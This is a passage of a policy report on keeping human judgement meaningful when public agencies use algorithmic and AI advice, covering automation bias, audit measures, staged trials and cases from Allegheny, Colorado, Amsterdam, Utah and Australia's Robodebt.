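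Monoculture also has advantages. A supplier can fix an error once for all fifty towns, and towns that pool their complaints will find a rare fault sooner. A town with 2,000 applications might see a particular fault twice a year and put it down to chance, while fifty such towns together would see it a hundred times. But somebody has to collect the complaints in one place, and towns with separate contracts have no particular reason to do that.

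The towns can measure how independent their decisions are by running, say, 300 valid claims through the procedures of the town, the county and the charity. If each wrongly refuses a tenth and their errors are independent, fewer than one claim on average would fail at all three. If twenty do, the three bodies share most of their mistakes, and an applicant refused by one has little to gain by trying another. To fix this without all buying different software, the charity could assess claims without software, or the appeals panel could read each file before seeing what the model proposed.

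## Checking whether advice remains advice

A caseworker or appeals panel that sees the software's recommendation before ruling can copy it. If the caseworker signs whatever the software proposes, the software is in effect making the decisions, even though it is on the "recommend" step.

Lawmakers tend to assume that an official advised by an algorithm will judge for herself. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions based solely on automated processing, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. The documents rarely cite evidence that these measures work, and most of the research Green reviewed suggests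 that people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. Green also warns that oversight rules let agencies and suppliers shift the blame for a faulty system to front-line staff.

### How advice hardens into decisions

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, leads to two kinds of mistake. A caseworker may refuse a family because the software reports that its income is too high, even though the file contains the letter ending the father's job. Or she may overlook an urgent case because the software did not flag it.

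*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks of automated advice when they are under heavy mental load. The review traced this automation bias to limited attention. Chatbots may make it worse, because they give their advice with fluent explanations that people find credible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the bias persists with newer AI tools, and its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result.

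An office can overload its caseworkers without meaning to. Suppose a rent caseworker has seven hours a day and rules on 12 applications, which leaves 35 minutes for each. When the office introduces software to advise her, her manager raises the target to 28. She now has 15 minutes for each, which is too short for a twenty-minute call to a landlord. Nobody has told her to stop using her judgement, but she can no longer find out the things that would lead her to disagree with the software.

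There is little direct evidence of how often targets have this effect in public offices. The closest comes from *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public sector workers in several countries. It raises the possibility that rising expectations are absorbing productivity gains and recommends that employers track workload and wellbeing as well as output. Front-line staff in the survey used generative AI at least as much as other workers but knew less about the rules for using it.

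Her own interests may also push the caseworker to agree. Suppose she thinks a recommendation has a probability q of being wrong. Let a be the trouble she gets into if she overrides it and turns out to be mistaken, b the trouble if she follows it and it turns out to be wrong, and c the work of writing down her reasons for departing from it. Overriding is better for her only if qb > (1 − q)a + c, that is, if

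q > (a + c)/(a + b).

Suppose an official would spend ten hours explaining herself after wrongly overriding the software, and ten after wrongly accepting its proposal. If she need not write any reasons, she overrides whenever an error is more likely than not. If overriding requires a form that takes an hour, she has to be 55 per cent sure of an error. But if the form is required and her manager blames the software for mistakes she shared with it, so that wrongly accepting a proposal takes only two hours to explain, she has to be 92 per cent sure. An office that wants real judgement should therefore worry less about the form than about how managers react after a mistake. It could also ask for a short reason whether she agrees or not. Poland's labour offices asked for one only when staff departed from the proposal.

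### A fault in Allegheny County

Some of the best evidence on officials at work comes from an accident at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They make more than 80 of these decisions a day (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20. It uses administrative records to estimate how likely a child is to be reported again and to be removed from home, and it shows the highest score in the family. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the screen labels the investigation "mandatory", and a worker who wants to skip it needs a supervisor's approval.

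For a time, faulty database queries replaced some of the tool's inputs with zeros, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. Their data cover 11,802 reports and exclude those the law required the county to investigate.

The workers clearly paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after its arrival, but chose different ones. Among cases that a working tool would have labelled mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent. Yet they did not simply obey it, investigating 66 per cent of the cases the screen labelled mandatory and only 57 per cent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake.

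The workers were better at catching scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. The investigators who visited these families accepted more than half of the first group for services and 15 per cent of the second. When a case should have been mandatory, the workers were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

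These results are encouraging, but the nine-point gap for wrongly labelled cases is modest, and more than half of those families were still investigated. Most of the errors were small, so many of these families probably had corrected scores just below 18, and some may have needed a visit anyway. The errors are also measured against the tool's own corrected score, which can be wrong, although the investigators' findings support the same conclusion.

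De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers caught errors partly because they could still open the underlying records, and partly because they had learned the job before the score existed. The second advantage disappears as staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers at a child abuse hotline followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. Following a score more closely is not always a mistake, but an office that passes an audit in its first year with a score could fail it in its fifth, when few of its staff have worked without one.

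### Departing from a score for good reasons

The Allegheny data show whether workers noticed errors, but not whether children were safer. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) measured children's safety in a randomised trial in Colorado with 4,681 reports. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could consult a score similar to Allegheny's, which they were free to ignore. They looked at it in at least 73 per cent of those decisions.

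Children whose team had access to the score later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group. The teams shifted investigations towards children who were being harmed and away from children in better health, without investigating more families overall or more of the high-scoring ones. The gains were largest in complicated cases. The teams' notes suggest that the score saved them from piecing together a family's history, so they talked more about what had recently changed.

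The law did not allow Grimon and Mills to let the algorithm decide alone, so they estimated how it would have performed. They conclude that the teams using the score probably did better than the score alone would have, on both children's health and equal treatment. An auditor who counted each departure from a high score as a failure would have marked down a process that was protecting children.

Other child welfare workers are also wary of the scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, another Colorado county. The caseworkers noticed very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they argued that the algorithm relied too heavily on old records and did not account for context,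 and they seldom changed their decision to match it. The transcripts alone cannot show whether those arguments came from good judgement or stubbornness. Snow's *From satisficing to artificing* reports interviews with officials who use algorithmic tools. Most combined the tool with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few deferred to it. Interviews probably understate deference, though, because people may not notice when they defer.

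### Overriding good advice

American judges are the standard example of harmful overrides. Green reports that in several places they often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which kept more people in jail. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Fear of blame may explain part of this, because a judge risks more by releasing a defendant who then commits a crime than by jailing one needlessly.

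Officials can also be selective about which advice they accept. In two experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance along with evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's, but they followed either more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern did not appear in a later round with Dutch civil servants, possibly because a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm was still fresh. An office should therefore compare override rates across groups of applicants, since a caseworker may question the software carefully for some people and hardly at all for others.

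*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) is the test of current technology that comes closest to the conditions of a welfare office. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance. A control group answered without the chatbot and averaged 49 per cent correct. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion next to each question. The researchers chose these suggestions beforehand so that they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53 to 100 per cent.

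The chatbot's suggestions raised caseworkers' average score by 21 percentage points, and by 27 points when the chatbot was at least 96 per cent accurate. But on questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, seeing it cut accuracy by 18 points, from 38 per cent to about 20. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, by about two-thirds. A correct suggestion raised accuracy only to 73 per cent, so caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. Even with a perfect chatbot, caseworkers got only 65 per cent of the hardest questions right.

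Suppose a chatbot is right 85 per cent of the time, like a real one the experiment drew on, and its errors fall evenly across such questions. Caseworkers would then answer 0.85 × 73 + 0.15 × 20, or about 65 per cent, correctly. That is much better than the 38 per cent they get alone, but worse than the 85 per cent they would get by copying every answer.

The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, and they reported following it about 70 per cent of the time, whatever its quality. Unlike the caseworker in the earlier weighting example, they did not know how much weight the system's advice deserved.

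In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), military cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and members of the public in 9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The experiment did not test whether people miss problems that the system fails to flag.

Each food assistance question had one right answer, and caseworkers had only a short card of facts about the client, with no way to find out more. The Colorado teams had the caller's report and the whole family file, while the score covered only past records. This difference probably explains much of why overrides helped in Colorado and hurt in the food assistance cases. An official who has no facts beyond the system's can improve on its answers only by applying the rules better than it does, and officials often don't do that on hard questions.

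### What pooled experiments show

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Because the studies recorded results in different units, they measured differences in standard deviations. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The loss was concentrated in tasks where people choose among fixed options, as a caseworker does when she grants or refuses an application.

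When people alone did better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI alone did better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people were 81 per cent accurate at classifying pictures of birds and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate and the AI 73, and together they reached only 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

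In October 2026 the same team repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and code 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. So more capable models have not solved the problem. The 0.35 estimate comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers also tested the AI alone, and the results vary a great deal between experiments.

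For the rent office, this means that a caseworker's signature is not a safeguard in itself. The software is almost certainly better at calculating income, so her corrections there may do net harm. She is better at judging questions such as how long a landlord will wait, and there the two together could do better than either alone. An average over all applications would hide this difference, so an auditor should check each type of question separately.

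### What an auditor can measure

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it is easy to misread. Suppose two rent caseworkers, Anna and Ben, each override 40 of 1,000 software recommendations. If they had written down their own rulings first, Anna's would have differed from the software's in 45 cases and Ben's in 100, so she gave way in 5 cases and he gave way in 60. Both have an override rate of 4 per cent, but Anna's is low because she rarely disagreed with the software, while Ben gave way in most of the cases where he disagreed. A low rate can also mean that staff steer the result through the answers they enter, as some did in Poland.

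A high override rate proves just as little. If 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a caseworker who overrides 50 at random will correct two or three and reverse about 47 correct ones, raising the number of errors from 50 to about 95. A colleague who overrides only 12, of which ten are wrong, reduces the errors to 42.

| Measure | How to collect it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate by office, type of case and group of applicants, with refusals counted separately | The system's logs | Good software and careless staff both produce a low rate |
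| Whether overrides improve the ruling | An outside reviewer rules on a mix of overridden and accepted cases without seeing either earlier ruling | The reviewer misses what the caseworker learned by telephone, unless she wrote it down |
| Time and steps per case | Logs of how long each file was open, which records staff looked at and whether they made a call | Staff can take a long time and still follow the software |
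| Response to planted errors | The auditor changes some recommendations and sees who notices | Staff look harder if they know which week the test is on |

The override rate is more useful when compared across offices. If nine offices question one refusal in twenty and the tenth office questions none, the tenth either has unusually simple cases or isn't reading them. The separate count for refusals also matters legally because of the SCHUFA judgment.

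Very short decision times are good evidence that an office has stopped judging cases itself. A clerk who has ten minutes for 400 parking permits has a second and a half for each, which is enough to show that the clerk isn't judging them. But a longer decision time doesn't confirm that someone is judging well. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without, although their accuracy was very different.

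Planting errors in the software's recommendations is the closest an auditor can come to repeating on purpose what happened in Allegheny by accident. The auditor takes live applications, reverses some of the recommendations and passes them to caseworkers in the normal queue. A supervisor holds back the decision letters so that no family receives a false refusal. Other caseworkers get the same applications with no recommendation. If they decide 80 per cent correctly and those who saw the false recommendations decide 50 per cent correctly, the false advice has lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points. Without the second group, the auditor could not tell whether caseworkers had followed the software or would have made the same mistakes anyway.

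The planted errors should resemble those the software makes, such as counting a payment twice, rather than ones anybody would notice, such as a negative income. They should include wrongful payments as well as wrongful refusals. The auditor also needs some correct recommendations that look odd, to see how often staff reject good advice. Twenty planted errors are too few, since a catch rate of about 50 per cent would be uncertain by some 22 percentage points either way. With 60, the margin is about 13 points. Staff should know in advance that such tests happen and that managers will not use the results to punish anyone. Otherwise they may override recommendations at random to look alert.

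### Designs that keep people judging

One option is to have the caseworker record a ruling before the software shows its own. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments, asking people to decide first reduces their reliance on bad advice. However, it takes time, and a caseworker who has committed herself may stick to her answer when the software is right, which would have hurt the caseworkers in Los Angeles. It also gives an auditor exactly the figures that separated Anna from Ben. An office could get most of the value of these figures by asking for a first ruling on a random fifth of applications.

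Allegheny's screen may partly help keep the score advisory. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a social worker who scrolls past the caller's report and then clicks a button to see the score on a red, yellow and green thermometer. She has read the report by then, but the description doesn't mention her writing down what she thinks of it.

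The evidence on explanations is mixed. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 data, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, though that might only mean that people followed a better AI more often. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out. An explanation such as "The March payslip is missing" is easy to check, while a list of twelve weighted risk factors is hard to check and may only make the advice seem more certain. Gosciak and colleagues suggest quoting the exact rule next to the advice but have not yet tested this.

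Splitting the work between people and AI has somewhat better support. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis gave them separate parts of a task, too few to show a reliable gain. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work did better in comparisons with people alone and with the better of people or AI alone. This is only a correlation, and designs that divide the work may differ in other ways. Still, dividing the work suits a rent office. The software could settle the income calculation, and the caseworker could decide whether the need is urgent without seeing a proposal from the software.

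An agency can also limit who sees the score. Allegheny County says that neither the investigator who visits a family nor any later caseworker sees it. Their findings therefore remain a separate check on the hotline's decision, which is also why they were useful to De-Arteaga and colleagues.

Group discussion might help too, but the evidence is weaker. The Colorado teams discussed each family together, and the score reduced inequalities more in larger teams. However, workers were not assigned to teams at random, so the larger teams may have differed in other ways.

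Requiring a supervisor's approval to depart from the system's advice makes sense only where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Allegheny requires it when staff want to leave a high-scoring family alone, because a child in danger might then go unvisited. In the rent office the worse mistake is a wrongful refusal, so a second person should sign every refusal, whether the system or a staff member proposed it.

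A field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency suggests that how much an agency imposes can matter more than how good the software is (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026, *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*). When an algorithm replaced managers in assigning cases, the share of cases that analysts finished on time fell by 5 percentage points, because managers had been giving complex cases to experienced staff. When the agency only suggested completion dates, the share rose by about 4 points. The experiment measured speed rather than the quality of decisions, and it concerned managing staff rather than ruling on applications.

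If caseworkers still accept most planted errors after the office has cut their caseload and changed the screen, the system is no longer on the "recommend" step. The office should list it as "decide unless overridden" and check again whether the law allows that for this kind of case.

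## Testing a system before giving it more authority

Suppose the rent office's caseworkers catch most planted errors, and the council now wants the system to pay some applicants by itself. The supplier will probably suggest a pilot in which the office uses the system for three months and sees how it goes. But if nobody has written down how well the office works today, or what result would end the pilot, almost any outcome could be called a success. A staged trial takes longer, but the town learns from each stage before exposing more people to the system's mistakes.

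### Four stages

The office should measure its present work before the supplier installs anything. For about three months, it should record how long rulings take, how many refusals the appeals panel overturns, and how much two caseworkers differ when they assess the same application separately. It should also compare these figures across groups of applicants. It cannot collect this baseline once caseworkers have started to use the system.

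The next stage is a shadow trial, in which the system processes live applications but caseworkers cannot see its outputs until the ruling is out. This shows how well the system handles this year's rents and payslip formats that are new to it. It cannot show how caseworkers will react to advice, so in the third stage the office shows them the system's recommendation for a random half of the applications and compares the rulings with those on the other half, much as Grimon and Mills did with Colorado's child-protection teams.

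The system starts making decisions only after testing, and only in a narrow class of cases. At the rent office, these could be cases that clearly qualify for payment, where the income is well below the limit, the arrears are well above the threshold and the landlord has confirmed the debt. Caseworkers still decide all unusual cases and make all refusals.

| Stage | What the office measures | Who may stop the trial | Result that permits the next step |
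|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Delays, errors and overturned refusals, by group | The council | The office misses the standard the council has set |
| Shadow trial | The system's errors on about 200 live applications that two caseworkers also assess | The council and the head of the office | The system's errors are no larger than the caseworkers', overall or in any group big enough to compare |
| Advice on real cases | Accuracy and delays with and without advice, and how many planted errors staff catch | Also a panel of tenants and caseworkers | Rulings are at least as accurate with advice, but the office still misses the standard |
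| Decisions on clear payments | Every payment, checked within a day | Also the outside auditor and the appeals panel | No serious error in 300 payments, after which the office may check a random sample |

The figures are examples, and a council should set its own before the first stage. If advice clears the backlog in the third stage, the office passes the necessity test, so the trial has succeeded and the system stays at "recommend".

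As fewer officials look at each case, mistakes become harder to notice, so the list of people who can stop the trial grows. Each of them should be able to stop it without asking those who approved it, and the caseworkers must be able to take over the same day.

A trial also needs a way to reduce the system's authority. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats an AI's authority as a weight α between 0 and 1. The organisation acts on α times the AI's proposal plus (1 − α) times the proposal of an established, separately validated process. If the system proposes eight weeks of rent, the caseworker proposes four, and α is 0.25, the family gets five. Dixon compared several ways of setting α on simulated data and past market prices. A policy that kept adjusting α to the evidence did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good, and a policy that quickly cut α back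 did best when the AI stayed poor. Nobody has shown that this works in a welfare office, where many rulings are yes or no. But Dixon's requirements that an AI's reported confidence not earn it more authority and that the older process stay in working order apply there too.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a system on real welfare applicants and then gave it up. The project followed a national scandal, which led the government to resign, in which the Dutch authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud and an algorithm played a leading part. In 2021 the city began an experiment to show that it could use AI against welfare fraud ethically and effectively, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of reporting on the project.

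The system, Smart Check, advised on which welfare applications staff should investigate before paying. Caseworkers had previously made that choice. The Municipality of Amsterdam explained in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, that people entitled to welfare were also being investigated, and that it hoped to spare more of them. It also wanted to keep people from receiving money they would later have to repay.

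The city put a lot of work into fairness. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that followed the project, says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that the city spent hundreds of thousands of euros, hired consultants, spoke to academics and chose an explainable model over more opaque ones. When early tests showed ethnic bias, it adjusted the model. Smart Check used 15 data points, including some on income, assets, housing and earlier benefits. The city also assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, and trained staff not to trust the result too much.

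The city also consulted a council of welfare recipients, the people the system would score. They sharply criticised the project, but the city went ahead with the pilot.

From April to July 2023, Smart Check labelled live applications as worth investigating or not. An enforcement officer checked whether each flagged application needed an investigation, a second officer investigated, and an employee of another department ruled on the application. The system was therefore on the "recommend" step. The city was confident at this point because its analysis had found that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it picked out applications better than staff did.

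The live pilot contradicted both findings. Smart Check was still biased, including against women, and no more effective than the caseworkers. The register lists September 2023 as the algorithm's end date. Political pressure grew, and in the autumn of 2024 the city shelved the whole project.

The trial succeeded in one respect, because the city found the failure before the system became routine. The fairness work had probably corrected an imbalance in past applications that differed from the one among 2023 applicants. A shadow trial could have exposed the skewed labels without anyone being investigated because of them. But it would not have shown whether the labels were correct unless staff also investigated a random sample of the applications that Smart Check had passed.

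A small pilot can miss a bias like this. Suppose a system wrongly flags 20 per cent of the men and 25 per cent of the women who are entitled to welfare. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap by the usual statistical standard, a city needs about 1,100 entitled applicants of each sex. If a pilot with 150 of each finds "no significant difference", that is only weak evidence that there is no such gap.

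A pilot could not have resolved objections to the scoring itself. Lighthouse Reports found that participants and experts drew different lessons from the failure and disagreed about whether some uses of AI are incompatible with human rights. A city should hear such objections while it is still choosing the project's aim. If it consults the people affected, it should tell them whether their advice can stop the project or only change its design.

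The city has not corrected its public account either. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the algorithm as out of use but still lists the old claims about equal treatment and better selection. An official elsewhere who reads only that page would think the model had done well, so results should be published alongside the original claims.

### Rotterdam's risk scores

In Rotterdam, outsiders could examine the system only after the city had used it on residents, and journalists had to reconstruct the scores. Lighthouse Reports found that an earlier algorithm ranked welfare recipients partly on their clothing and their fluency in Dutch, and that it singled out single mothers with migrant backgrounds. According to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023), seeming shy to the social worker also counted against people. Recipients could not find out whether they were on the list or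 why, yet an investigation could cost them their benefits.

Both cities ended up with biased systems, but Amsterdam's openness made the bias in its model easier to find and prove. When Lighthouse Reports asked for Smart Check's code and documents, the city handed them over at once. The GDPR stopped the city from sharing applicants' data, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only the totals. A small town could offer the same arrangement to an auditor or a university without releasing any applicant's file.

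### Utah's acne prescriptions and rare errors

Utah lets some AI systems gain authority as they complete more cases. One of them, from Nolla Health, prescribes acne creams to adults who have not seen a doctor. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. In the third stage, physicians review a sample each week. The pilot ends in October 2027.

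After 100 patients, the system moves on the authority ladder from "recommend" to something close to "decide subject to appeal." Utah's AI office posted a draft law in November 2026 that counts a review as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the particular output before it reaches the patient (Nonalgorithmic, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*, 2026). The later stages of the acne pilot have no such review.

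The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the general scheme with slightly different review intervals. At first, two physicians must approve each prescription. To advance, a system must have at least 95 per cent agreement with physicians and miss no "hard stops", which are conditions such as pregnancy that should make it refuse to prescribe. Later checks must cover at least 10 per cent of prescriptions.

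These counts are too small to detect a rare serious error. If the true failure rate is p and failures are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails three patients in a hundred has about a 5 per cent chance of a clean record after 100 patients. The usual shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean cases, which gives an approximate 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate.

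| Cases without a failure | Failure rate still compatible with that record (95 per cent confidence) | Chance of seeing at least one failure if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 500 | 0.6 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 95 per cent |

The table's figures apply only if the reviewer notices every failure. If she misses half of them, finding none in 100 cases is compatible with a failure rate of about 6 per cent.

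A trial tests hard stops even less well than the number of patients suggests, because some stops apply to few patients. If 1 patient in 200 is pregnant, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of the first 100 is, and then a record of no missed hard stops is no evidence of how the system handles pregnancy. Testers can make up patients who should trigger each stop. The rent office could likewise write test applications from a tenant with two employers, or one whose landlord is also her uncle. Made-up cases only find errors that somebody has thought of, so live cases are still needed to find the others.

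A random sample can miss rare but serious errors. If an office checks a random 10 per cent of payments and the system makes five serious errors in a year, there is a 59 per cent chance that the sample contains none of them. The office should use a random sample to estimate the error rate and also check every unusual payment, because errors are most likely there.

Under a rule that demands a perfect record, one unlucky case would end the trial of a good system. If the council wants to show that fewer than 1 payment in 100 is seriously wrong, it needs about 300 checked payments with no serious error, 475 with one, or 630 with two. It has to choose one of these targets at the start, because a system that gets exactly 1 payment in 100 seriously wrong has a 5 per cent chance of passing at 300 payments, but about 9 per cent if the office lets it try again at 475 and 630.

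Agreement rates cannot replace a count of serious errors. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 89 to 98 per cent, and the five disagreements might be trivial or dangerous. Agreement with staff is also a doubtful measure, as the rent office's past rulings showed. In another Utah pilot, a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The American College of Physicians wrote that agreement rates alone do not establish that this tool is safe to use independently.

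Doctronic's figures also show why a town needs its own live results. Before the launch, the company reported that its system's treatment plans matched physicians' in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent care cases, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. In the pilot's first five months, physicians agreed with 91 per cent of its renewal recommendations, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports. The two tasks differ, so this doesn't show that the system got worse, but only the second figure concerns renewals, the job the system was going to do. The reviewing physicians also worked for Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent review.

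Utah did make one good correction to its prescription renewal pilot. The pilot covered 192 drugs, and its next phase could originally begin after 250 prescriptions in total, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Now each group of medications needs 250 of its own. Good results with blood pressure tablets are little evidence that a system can handle antidepressants, just as 300 correct payments to tenants with one employer are little evidence that it can handle payments to the self-employed.

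The state's handling of benefits is less convincing. About three months into the renewal pilot, it had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Measuring safety first is sensible, but the system may already be deciding alone by the time the state measures the benefits, which are supposed to justify that authority under the added value test.

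Utah's rules on stopping are stricter than most. Severe adverse events must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and all prescriptions then go back to physicians for approval. The state may also end a pilot at any time and for any reason, but the medical licensing board had no such power. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement late. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), which is dated the next day. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the state declined to suspend the pilot. The state had a reasonable case, since physicians were still approving every renewal. Even so, the office that had approved the trial was judging the objection to it, and its legal duties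 include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public. The board now has a working group that comments on proposals.

A small number of test cases is defensible for acne creams mainly because mistakes with them seldom do lasting harm, and the pilot excludes severe acne and all oral drugs. Wrongly paying rent help also seldom does lasting harm. Wrongly refusing it does far more damage, so the council might want to know that this happens less than once in 1,000 refusals. It would need 3,000 refusals without a serious error, which would take five years in a town that refuses 600 applications a year.

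### Testing that towns can share

Fifty towns of that size would together reach 3,000 refusals in about five weeks. Pooling their results works only if they all run the same version of the system. Each town should also report its own figures, since an average could hide one where the system does badly.

Pooling would also help with skills, which many councils lack. ai@cam's *Three things councils need to know about governing AI* (2026), from a University of Cambridge programme, reports that councils in England have the right values but struggle to build them into routine work. Transparency and data protection tend to become routine because councils already keep records and follow privacy law. Fairness often remains an intention because someone has to judge how a system affects different groups, and no existing form covers that. The researchers warn that central government can add to the burden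 by issuing more principles without usable tools. They recommend adapting existing procedures, such as equality assessments and purchasing rules, but warn that standard forms can turn into box-ticking.

A municipal association or a national body could therefore supply the tools for a trial. It could keep a library of difficult test applications, write the program that compares rulings, calculate sample sizes and lend a statistician. Utah does something similar by contracting with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Doing this work for many local bodies at once makes it cheaper or better, as it did for the crime laboratories that served many police departments.

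The shared body should not choose the system. If it publishes a list of approved products, a small council will find it hard to buy anything else or to refuse them all, and the shared body will have taken over much of the decision. It can avoid this by publishing results without a verdict, for example that a system wrongly refused 3 in 100 self-employed tenants and 1 in 100 others. Each council can then decide whether that is good enough. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla Health, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to imply in its advertising that the state endorses it. Councils could put the same clause in their contracts.

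The body should not sell or promote the systems it tests, and suppliers should have no say in which test cases it uses. Even an independent tester has blind spots, though, and fifty towns that rely on it will share them, so each town should still run its own shadow trial on about 200 live applications. That is far too few to find a rare error, but enough to show that a town differs from the rest. If the shared tests found errors in 4 per cent of cases, the town should expect about eight. If it finds twenty, something about its tenants, landlords or records does not suit the system, and the trial should stay at the shadow stage until somebody finds the cause.

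## Keeping the power to object, override and withdraw

Amsterdam dropped Smart Check while the system was still a pilot. Withdrawing a system gets much harder once an agency has built its budget, staffing and public statements around it. In Australia, government lawyers questioned the central calculation of a debt-recovery scheme before it began, but the government took more than four years to stop it.

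### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. Its software, which used no machine learning, compared the income that people had declared to the benefits agency, Centrelink, with the income that their employers had reported to the tax office. The department had made such comparisons for years, but only to pick about 20,000 files a year for compliance officers to review. The officers contacted each person and, if necessary, asked the employer for pay records. At that pace, they would have needed 43 years to review the 866,857 possible overpayments that the new scheme was meant to cover.

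Income averaging made that volume possible. By law, a benefit depended on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figure often covered a whole year, and the software divided it evenly over the fortnights. For example, a benefit might be $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (all sums in this case are in Australian dollars). A woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and draws the full $500 for 13 fortnights, as the law allows. Her employer reports $13,000 for the year, which the software spreads over 26 fortnights as $500 each. It cuts her entitlement to $300 for each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefit and calculates a debt of 13 × $200, or $2,600.

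Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns a steady wage all year. But many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work, as the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021) points out.

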